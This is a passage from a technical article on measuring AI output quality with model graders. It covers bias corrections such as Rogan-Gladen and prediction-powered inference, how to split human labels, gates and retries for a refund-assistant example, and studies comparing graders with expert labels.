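The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, from 51% to 57%, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 base rates, using the same sample sizes. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every base rate, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few base rates.

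Grading more drafts would barely reduce the margin. Even with an unlimited number, it would be just under 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. The estimate of specificity alone accounts for about two thirds of the variance in this example.

A smaller set of labels leaves specificity very uncertain. If the shop has 30 negative examples and the grader catches 21, the estimated specificity is 0.7, but the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that behaves well on small samples, runs from about 0.52 to 0.83. With the other two numbers unchanged, the corrected value of a 54% pass rate would be 14% at the lower end of that interval and 51% at the upper end.

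At some point the correction does as much harm as good. With 15 labels of each kind, its standard error is about 13 points, and the bias it removes is 14. Lee and colleagues saw this when they ranked six chatbots using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They split the data at random 100 times and counted how often each method recovered the full ranking that human votes gave:

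| Grader and share of data used for calibration | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the chatbots almost correctly. Correcting the scores with few labels added noise and made the ranking worse. The correction helped only when the share of labels was four times as large.

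### Dividing the labels between good and bad outputs

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when

m₀ / m₁ = ((1 − θ)/θ) × √( q₀(1 − q₀) / (q₁(1 − q₁)) )

For the refund grader, the ratio is about 2.3, so 200 labels should go to 139 negative and 61 positive examples. This split reduces the margin only from 11.1 points to 10.5.

The shop doesn't know θ in advance, so Lee and colleagues propose a rule that uses the raw pass rate and a pilot of, for example, ten labels of each kind:

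m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) )

The rule assumes both error rates are close to zero. With the refund grader's true rates, the rule gives 119 negative and 81 positive examples, with a margin of 10.6 points. An even split is a reasonable choice here.

The best split between negative and positive examples changes a lot as the assistant improves. At a base rate of 90%, the exact formula gives only 29 negative examples and 171 positive ones, because the few bad drafts have little effect on the overall score. That split would be poor for a gate, where the main concern is how many bad drafts get through, because 29 negative examples would leave specificity about as uncertain as in the Wilson example. A team that wants to use the same labels for a score and a gate should collect more negative examples than the formula gives.

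Labelling mostly drafts that the grader failed biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, although it is a quick way to find unacceptable drafts, since 91% of failed drafts are unacceptable. If staff labelled 80 failed drafts and 20 passed ones, they would measure a specificity of about 92% instead of 70%, and a sensitivity of about 66% instead of 90%. They can correct this by choosing drafts at random within each group and weighting the labels by the groups' true sizes.

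### Prediction-powered inference and a changing base rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to correct a score, without needing sensitivity and specificity. Staff label a random sample of drafts, and the shop compares the grader's pass rate on that sample with the staff's. If the grader passes 54% and staff accept 40%, the shop subtracts 14 percentage points from the grader's pass rate on all the other drafts.

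A refinement, PPI++, controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

θ̂ = staff's rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other drafts − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any method of this general kind can achieve. Their formulas give these margins for the refund grader, with 200 drafts labelled at random and another 1,000 graded:

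| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Staff labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±10.6 points |
| PPI | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

So the shop would do better to ignore the grader and use only the labels than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI++ does only slightly better than the labels alone.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is almost no information. The paper doesn't report an interval for the labels alone, but the 41 to 49 labelled votes would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 by the ordinary formula. The graders therefore seem to have added no precision, which is unsurprising given that their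 J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that it still works when the base rate changes. Suppose the shop measured its grader when 40% of drafts were acceptable, and the assistant has since improved to 90%. The grader now passes 84%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 90%, which is right. PPI subtracts the old 14 points and gives 70%, and PPI++ with the old sample gives about 54%. Both assume that the new drafts resemble the labelled sample, while Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the grader's pass rates for acceptable and unacceptable drafts haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. PPI would also work if the shop labelled a fresh random sample of the new drafts, so the choice depends on whether it can do that for each version.

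Both methods fail if the kind of error changes. Suppose that, of the 600 unacceptable drafts in the error table, 400 give the wrong number of days and the grader catches 380 of them. The other 200 count the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery, and the grader catches only 40. It therefore catches 420 of the 600, which is the specificity of 0.7. Now the developers fix every wrong number, and the next 1,000 drafts contain 800 acceptable ones and 200 that count from purchase. The grader passes 720 of the acceptable drafts and 160 of the others, or 88% in total. From this, Rogan-Gladen gives an estimate of 97% and PPI with the old labels gives 74%, but 80% of the drafts are acceptable.

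Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows for error rates that vary between regions of the output. Separate error rates help when people can sort unlabelled outputs into groups, for instance by length or type of request. They don't help with the purchase-date mistake until someone notices that kind of mistake.

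Wrong labels are a worse problem, because the shop can't detect them from the data. If staff mistakenly accept a tenth of the 600 unacceptable drafts, perhaps because they haven't heard that the policy changed, they will accept 46% of all drafts. Both methods will converge on 46%, and collecting more labels from the same staff will make the shop more confident in the wrong number. To find the mistake, the shop needs someone who knows the current policy.

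### Comparing two models

Teams often want to know which of two models is better, and it is cheaper to measure the grader on one model's outputs and reuse the error rates for the other. The corrected difference between models A and B is then simply (p_A − p_B) / J. This works if the grader is equally accurate on both. If it isn't, the estimate for A, made with error rates measured on B, is off by

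[ θ_A × (q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q₀,A − q₀,B) ] / J_B

Dividing by J is again the danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this formula and shows that switching to PPI++ does not avoid the problem. If a team shares one set of labels between models and chooses λ to remove the bias, λ has to be 1/J, and PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Fiedler tried this on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. A third of the questions served for calibration. In biology, Gemma was really ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates of its lead were:

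| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The grader marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw scores ranked the wrong model first. Dividing the gap between the scores by Qwen's J of 0.38 more than doubled the wrong model's lead. Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong ranking, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

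Only PPI++ got the direction right, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler takes this as a reason to distrust every method when the grader is this poor. An unlucky choice of calibration questions may partly explain the result, since the experiment used a single split and PPI++ relies heavily on the labels when the grader is weak.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. In biology, this would have given clear warning, because the interval for the difference was far from zero. In mathematics, it would not have, because the interval included zero. The models were practically tied there, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A difference in J that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to distort a close comparison.

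The ranking can even come out exactly backwards when the models are better than the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for a simple case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. For example, say a grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks a model right whenever the two agree. A model that gets those 80 and five more right disagrees with the grader on five questions, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the same 80 and ten more right scores only 90. Real models don't improve this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3-70B grade ten leading models in the same way on the benchmark MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order.

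### When the labels alone do better

Every correction needs human labels, so a team could always spend them on estimating quality directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction makes better use of them. They assume that people label a random sample and that grading is free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the corrected score has the lower variance when

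θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The condition is easiest to meet when the base rate θ is 0.5, where q has to be above about 0.854. When θ is 0.9, q has to be above about 0.93. The refund grader, with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, doesn't meet the corresponding condition for unequal rates at any θ.

Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, and all fell short of the threshold, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when used to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's answers. So a fairly small model can meet the threshold on a suitable task. On Chatbot Arena, even a very good grader may be unable to meet it, because users with different tastes will vote differently on similar answers.

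The threshold doesn't apply to PPI++. With the best λ, PPI++ never has a higher variance than the labels alone, so what matters is how much it saves. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can make a set of labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. For the refund grader ρ² is about 0.35 and the limit is 1.53, so 200 labels can do the work of at most 307, however many drafts the grader reads.

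Their main theorem applies when the grader agrees with the labels at least 50% of the time but is no better than the model it grades, meaning that its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are acceptable. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so adding the grader helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels. The theorem does not apply to the refund assistant, because the grader agrees with staff on 78% of drafts and only 40% are acceptable. If 90% were acceptable, agreement would be 88% and the theorem would apply, but the grader would increase the effective number of labels by a factor of only 1.3.

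The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts and labels on a random sample. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit for PPI to graders that give probabilities, and they discuss several ways around it:

- Checking may be much easier than doing the task. If the grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI rises from two to eight.
- The model may be weak. When they had leading models grade Llama-2-7B on MMLU, the possible gain exceeded two.
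- A team can sample separately from different groups of questions, but in their experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling with labels alone.

The possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two in every comparison on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, except those involving Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often much lower. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem concerns how the grader compares with the model it grades, so it would apply equally to a pair of today's models.

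High agreement alone doesn't show that a grader saves any labels. If 90% of drafts are acceptable, a grader that passed a random 90% of them would agree with staff 82% of the time, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the labels, so it would save none.

### What a gate lets through

A gate on a new version of the assistant still depends on a score, for instance whether at least 90% of its drafts are acceptable, so the corrections above can help. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses labelled outputs to estimate a grader's error rates, and builds from them a statistical test that controls the risk of a wrong decision even with limited data.

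A gate on individual drafts is different, because customers receive whatever it passes. Of the 540 drafts that the refund grader passes, 360 are acceptable, or 67%. The calculation is simplest in odds. Before grading, the odds that a draft is acceptable are 400 to 600. A pass multiplies them by

q₁ / (1 − q₀) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

which gives 2 to 1.

If the shop wants 95% of released drafts to be acceptable, it needs odds of 19 to 1, so a pass would have to multiply the odds by 28.5. With sensitivity at 0.9, the grader could pass no more than 3.2% of bad drafts, which means a specificity of about 0.97. Raising sensitivity would help little, because a grader that passed every acceptable draft but also 30% of bad ones would only bring the acceptable share to 69%. Improving the assistant would help much more than raising sensitivity, since the existing grader would reach 95% if 86% of the assistant's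 drafts were acceptable.

Showing that a grader is this good also takes many labels. Even if the grader caught every negative example, the shop would need about 125 such examples before the lower end of the Wilson interval reached 0.97.

Running a second check on the drafts that pass helps less if the same grader does it, because it tends to miss the same things. If the errors of the two checks were independent, the second would multiply the odds by 3 again, and 86% of released drafts would be acceptable. For the two kinds of mistake described earlier, suppose the grader misses 5% of wrong numbers and 80% of wrong starting dates on each reading. After two readings, it would pass 324 acceptable drafts, one with a wrong number and 128 with a wrong starting date, so only 72% of released drafts would be acceptable. A different grader that checks the starting date would help far more than a second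 reading by the same one.

### What retries can and can't fix

Suppose the assistant writes a new draft each time the grader fails one. If every new draft has the same 40% chance of being acceptable, and the grader's errors are independent from one draft to the next, each round passes two acceptable drafts for every unacceptable one. The share of passed drafts that are acceptable therefore stays at 67% however long the loop runs.

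Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that drafts fail by chance. The assistant may instead have a wrong belief about certain requests and repeat the mistake every time. The table compares these two extremes for 1,000 requests. In the second, the assistant always gets 400 requests right and the other 600 wrong, while the grader's errors remain independent.

| Attempts allowed | Released, fresh chance each time | Acceptable | Released, same mistake each time | Acceptable |
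|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 67% | 540 | 67% |
| 2 | 788 | 67% | 702 | 56% |
| 3 | 903 | 67% | 794 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 67% | 1,000 | 40% |

When the mistake persists, each attempt gives a bad draft another 30% chance of passing the gate. With unlimited attempts, every bad draft eventually passes, just as it would with no gate. Most real systems probably fall between the two extremes.

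Even with a fresh chance each time, retries increase the number of bad replies, so more customers get wrong information. Allowing unlimited attempts instead of one cuts the requests left for the shop's staff from 460 to none but raises the number of bad replies sent from 180 to 333. Limiting retries to one or two and having a person handle whatever still fails keeps more of the gate's benefit.

Retries can do better if the grader explains what was wrong and the assistant fixes it, but this only works on defects that the grader detects. Suppose the assistant perfectly repairs every bad draft that the grader fails, correcting 380 wrong numbers and 40 wrong starting dates, and every acceptable draft eventually passes. The 180 false passes are unchanged because the grader passed them the first time. Then 82% of the replies are acceptable, and 160 of the 180 bad ones have the wrong starting date.

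More rounds can't improve on this, since those drafts have already gone to customers. Without explanations, the gate would make this mistake more common among the replies customers receive. Drafts with a wrong starting date make up 20% of all drafts but 30% of those that pass (160 of 540), because the grader removes most of the other bad drafts and passes these.

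## Experiments that compare graders with expert labels

The claim that a language model can stand in for human raters became popular in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had six chatbots answer them. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81%.

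Both figures leave out ties. The 85% also leaves out cases where GPT-4 changed its preference when the two answers swapped places, because Zheng and colleagues counted those as ties. With ties included, GPT-4 still matched the humans, but the level of agreement was much lower. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would give 33%.

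Later studies found that how closely models agree with people depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models with people on 20 evaluation tasks. On one safety dataset with expert labels, seven models had agreement scores between −0.2 and 0.08, where 0 is no better than chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had a model mark answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the marks diverged substantially from those of the examining committee.

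### Experts as a yardstick

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how researchers now set up such a comparison. Its researchers sampled three cases for each of 53 conditions, 159 in all, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer them. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged whether each answer met each criterion, without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. To measure how well a physician does this task, the researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two. When those two disagreed on a criterion, a fourth physician decided it.

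The researchers considered the grader acceptable if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition makes it easier for a mediocre grader to pass when there are fewer labels, because the interval is wider. It would be safer to require the lower end of the interval to be above a fixed minimum.

The score in this study, and in much of the medical work, is macro-F1:

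F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cases that both the grader and the expert mark "met", FP the number that only the grader marks "met", and FN the number that only the expert marks "met". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". For the refund grader, F1 is 0.77 for acceptable drafts and 0.79 for unacceptable ones, so macro-F1 is 0.78. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses macro-F1 because, like balanced accuracy, it keeps the larger class from dominating the score.

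A grader's F1 can differ depending on whether it is calculated for the criteria that answers met or for those they didn't meet. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, the best grader had an F1 of 0.942, an accuracy of 91.1% and a kappa of 0.746 on 875 criteria. These three numbers are consistent only if the F1 is for criteria that the answers met. For criteria they didn't meet, F1 works out at about 0.81, and macro-F1, the average of the two, at about 0.88.

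Agreement between experts shows how hard the task is, but it doesn't prove that their labels are correct. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. If both are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 86% of the time, which is also how often a perfect grader would agree with either of them. So the agreement between experts isn't a ceiling on how often a grader can agree with them, although papers often call it one. If the physicians instead share a mistake, such as following an outdated guideline, they will agree with each other while both are wrong, and a grader that repeats the mistake will get credit for it.

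This also makes it hard to interpret a grader that beats the human figure. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a model "super-consistent" if it exceeds human consistency by more than one standard deviation. Such a model may simply be good at predicting the majority view. Zheng and colleagues similarly attribute GPT-4's lead over individual voters to its close alignment with the majority of humans.

Asking experts to approve a grader's verdicts is a weaker test than having them grade blind. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts called 96% of the automated gradings acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the scores experts had given independently correlated with the automated ones at only 0.54. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.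 Some may have noticed a mistake in their own judgment, but others were probably persuaded by a fluent explanation.

### Medical answers

In medicine, such tests usually follow HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a model grader decides whether an answer meets them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians also judge the criteria "met" or "not met", and macro-F1 measures how well the grader reproduces their verdicts.

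*JHealthBench-L* includes a recent check of graders on part of HealthBench's public data, covering 52 conversations and 412 items with 852 physician labels. Graders reached a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians. The physicians themselves often disagreed, scoring 0.728 against each other, five or six points above the graders. Random guessing would score around 0.5, so the graders were closer to guessing than to perfect agreement.

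This may be good enough to rank models, but an absolute score is harder to trust. *MedPsy* (2026) ran HealthBench with three graders. CompassJudger-2-32B consistently gave the highest scores and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, though all three ranked the released MedPsy models in the same order. If a hospital required a HealthBench score of at least 60%, the same model could pass or fail depending on which grader was used.

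Combining several graders helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with a cheaper kind of grader called a decision model. On 92 HealthBench verdicts that a decision model got wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across the paper's datasets, the median verdict of the three language models never beat the most accurate single grader, though the comparison favours that grader because the researchers chose it on the same data.

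When several graders make the same apparent error, they may share a blind spot, or the human label may be wrong and the graders right. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to reread the cases.

### Professional work

The highest recent agreement between automated graders and experts comes from tasks where experts hardly ever disagree with each other. *MKA* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks with criteria such as a computed value or a required field. Its automated grader gave the same verdict as a human rater 96.2% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The paper describes this as 96.4% of human agreement, but the grader disagreed with people about 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (3.8% of comparisons versus 0.2%). Three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria, so almost every disagreement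 between the grader and a rater is a mistake by the grader.

*MKA* takes its measure from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with much less clear-cut verdicts. *GDPval* collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without being told whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI trained a grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

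Part of the remaining disagreement in GDPval must come from taste, because the experts also considered style, layout and relevance. The five-point gap therefore doesn't show how often the grader missed a real error. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they don't provide automated grades for all 220 tasks because of its limitations.

| Study and material | Grader with people | People with each other |
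|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, pairs of chatbot answers without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, pairs of professional work | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA*, objective criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *JHealthBench-L*, HealthBench criteria (macro-F1) | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The graders can't be ranked from these rows because the measures and tasks differ. A grader with 66% agreement on GDPval could be better than one with 85% on MT-Bench.

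### Replicating research papers

In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors on a rubric that breaks the work down into small requirements, 8,316 in total. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so they built a model grader, and also a separate test of graders called JudgeEval. For this test, people graded partial replications of five papers, and the researchers treated their verdicts as correct. They reported macro-F1 by type of requirement:

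| Grader | Overall | Code is written | Code runs | Results match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader, since o1 costs over twelve times as much for almost the same score. But o3-mini's overall score of 0.83 overstates its reliability in the main experiment, where the best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned nearly all its points on requirements for writing code, the kind o3-mini graded least reliably. The agent met 35.4% of those requirements, but only 1.8% of those for running the code and 0.7% of those for matching results.

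The replications in JudgeEval were also either new or adapted from the original authors' code, whereas PaperBench grades submissions by agents, which may fail in other ways. Because *PaperBench* treats the human grades as ideal, readers can't tell whether a second expert would have scored 0.95 or 0.80. Newer graders would probably do better than these old ones, but they would still need to be tested on agents' submissions.

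### Answers that are objectively right or wrong

Some benchmarks use questions with known answers instead of expert opinion. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) pairs a correct response to a difficult question with an incorrect one, and the grader has to pick the correct one. According to a review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the set has 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each pair is tested in both orders. GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. Reward models, which produce a score and are used mainly to train other models, were right 59% to 64% of the time.

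Graders have improved a great deal since 2024. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested seven recent models, including Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, and reports two figures for each, which range from 67% to 94% on JudgeBench. All are multiples of 1/154, which suggests that the test used only some of the 350 pairs, so the gain may be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks.

The same models did much worse on Arena-Expert, scoring between 59% and 66%. Its labels are people's preferences between answers to expert-level questions. Kimi-K3 had the highest single score on JudgeBench, 93.5%, and the lowest on Arena-Expert, 59.0%. A model can work out which answer to a JudgeBench mathematics problem is right, but it can't work out which of two correct answers a particular Arena-Expert user will prefer, and two users might disagree. The low Arena-Expert scores may therefore reflect inconsistent labels as much as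 weak graders.

A grader can't score well against an objective answer key by sharing people's mistakes. But these keys exist only for questions that somebody has already answered, and much of the work that companies want to grade has no key.

### When the grader doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader's accuracy depends on its own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, for example on how to account for a two-year telephone lease. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses correct, incorrect or unsure. For the finance questions, the annotators were the professionals who had written them.

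Five of the six models then served as graders. Since each had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong. They gave the grader either no reference answer, its own answer or an expert's answer. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the human annotators:

| | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two responses, questions it got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
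| Comparing two responses, questions it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Marking one response, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one response, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o graded responses poorly on questions it couldn't answer. Giving it its own answer made its grading slightly worse, because it was then checking responses against a wrong solution. An expert's answer recovered most of the lost agreement with the expert labels. With expert answers, even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

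Zheng and colleagues recommended giving a grader its own answer as a reference. On ten mathematics questions, each tested with the answers in both orders, this reduced how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 times out of 20 to 3. But when Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A grader that checks against its own solution can therefore become more consistent and still be wrong on the hardest questions.

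A model can write the reference answer, as long as somebody checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders had an average kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the expert's. When the researchers put an error into the expert's answer, kappa fell to 0.21, so using an unchecked reference can be worse than using none.

All the graders in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models could answer many more of the finance questions, and the JudgeBench results suggest they would also grade the answers better. The refund shop may not see the same improvement, because a grader that reasons better still needs a copy of the shop's current policy.

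A reference answer isn't always the best thing to give a grader. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a grader on 500 pairs and found a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it. On 310 summaries, where many different wordings are acceptable, the reference led the grader to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. For the refund assistant, the policy is therefore probably a better reference than a sample reply.

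### What an average hides

Agreement rates are usually averaged over many cases, most of which may be easy. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people almost 100% of the time when one chatbot was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. A developer deciding whether to release a slightly improved version is nearly always comparing two closely matched chatbots.

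*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how chatbots search old conversations, shows how much agreement can depend on which cases are reviewed. Two people reviewed 125 automated verdicts. About 100 were a random sample, and the rest came from groups that the researchers apparently picked to see whether a disagreement could change their conclusions. The first reviewer agreed with the grader on 91 of 98 verdicts (93%) in the random sample and 103 of 119 (87%) overall. That leaves 12 agreements in 21 cases (57%) outside the random sample. The two reviewers agreed with each other about as often on these cases, in 14 of 24 (58%).

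Rare but severe errors are even easier to miss. If ten of the shop's 1,000 drafts revealed another customer's address, missing all ten would lower a grader's agreement with the expert labels by only one percentage point. The failure would show up only if specificity were measured on those drafts alone.

Averaging the experts' marks can also hide a serious error that only one expert noticed. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, people disagreed substantially about individual statements, but the grader's scores on 59 of them had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the average human score. The researchers take this as evidence that the grader captures the experts' general view, which is reasonable when the aim is to rank systems.

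In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave a Thai bar exam essay marks of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave the 1 explained that the candidate had left out Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. Three language models gave the essay between 5.5 and 6, very close to the human average of 5.3. All three identified the missing section, and one labelled it decisive, but they still rated the reasoning acceptable.

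The first examiner was not obviously right, since two colleagues disagreed. Neither 1 nor 5.5 is the correct mark until an exam board decides whether a candidate who omits a provision should lose nearly all the marks.

### Rules that the labels don't cover

The experts in these experiments mostly applied knowledge shared across a profession. Much of it is in textbooks, statutes and accounting standards, and a model was probably trained on many of these. But an organisation's own rules may exist only in an internal document, contradict the usual practice or have changed recently. A high macro-F1 on HealthBench is almost no evidence that the same model would detect the error in a draft that counts the shop's 30 days from purchase instead of delivery.

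Agreement can be high even when the grader checks the wrong thing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether graders can tell if a document is out of date, using records with deliberate gaps. It scores the grader's reason as well as its verdict, because graders easily flag the right item for the wrong reason. If the refund grader fails the 14-day draft because a refusal sounds unhelpful, the verdict still counts as correct in the error table.

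Most of the studies also don't test the rubrics themselves. They measure whether a grader applies the written criteria as an expert would, so a grader isn't penalized for ignoring a criterion that the rubric omits. Expert labels won't reveal the omission either if the experts grade only against the rubric.

Better reporting would help readers judge whether a result applies to them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state whether they checked an automated grader against people, how many people took part, what qualified them and how closely they agreed with the grader. To measure how well a grader applies the refund shop's policy, the shop's own staff would have to label its drafts, including some where the policy differs from most shops'.

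## Experiments that change the prompt, the output or the incentive

Agreement with experts measures how often a grader is right on one set of outputs, under one prompt. To find out what affects the grader's verdicts, researchers change one thing, such as the examples in the prompt or the length of an answer, and keep the quality of the output as constant as they can. Other experiments train a model using the grader's scores and check whether the model improves or only gets higher scores.

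### Labelled examples in the prompt

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small grader, Llama-3.1-8B, four labelled examples and had it compare answers about videos with reference answers. They varied how many of the four examples were marked acceptable and left the answers unchanged. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, people accepted 56.5% of the answers:

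| Positive examples out of four | Grader accepts | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three positive examples, the grader passed 66 of the 87 unacceptable answers, a specificity of 24%, compared with 62% when it had one positive example. Its acceptance rate also jumped on the second dataset, to 83%, while people accepted 63.5% of the answers. Mostly negative examples didn't cause a corresponding drop in acceptance, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to the grader's existing tendency to accept answers.

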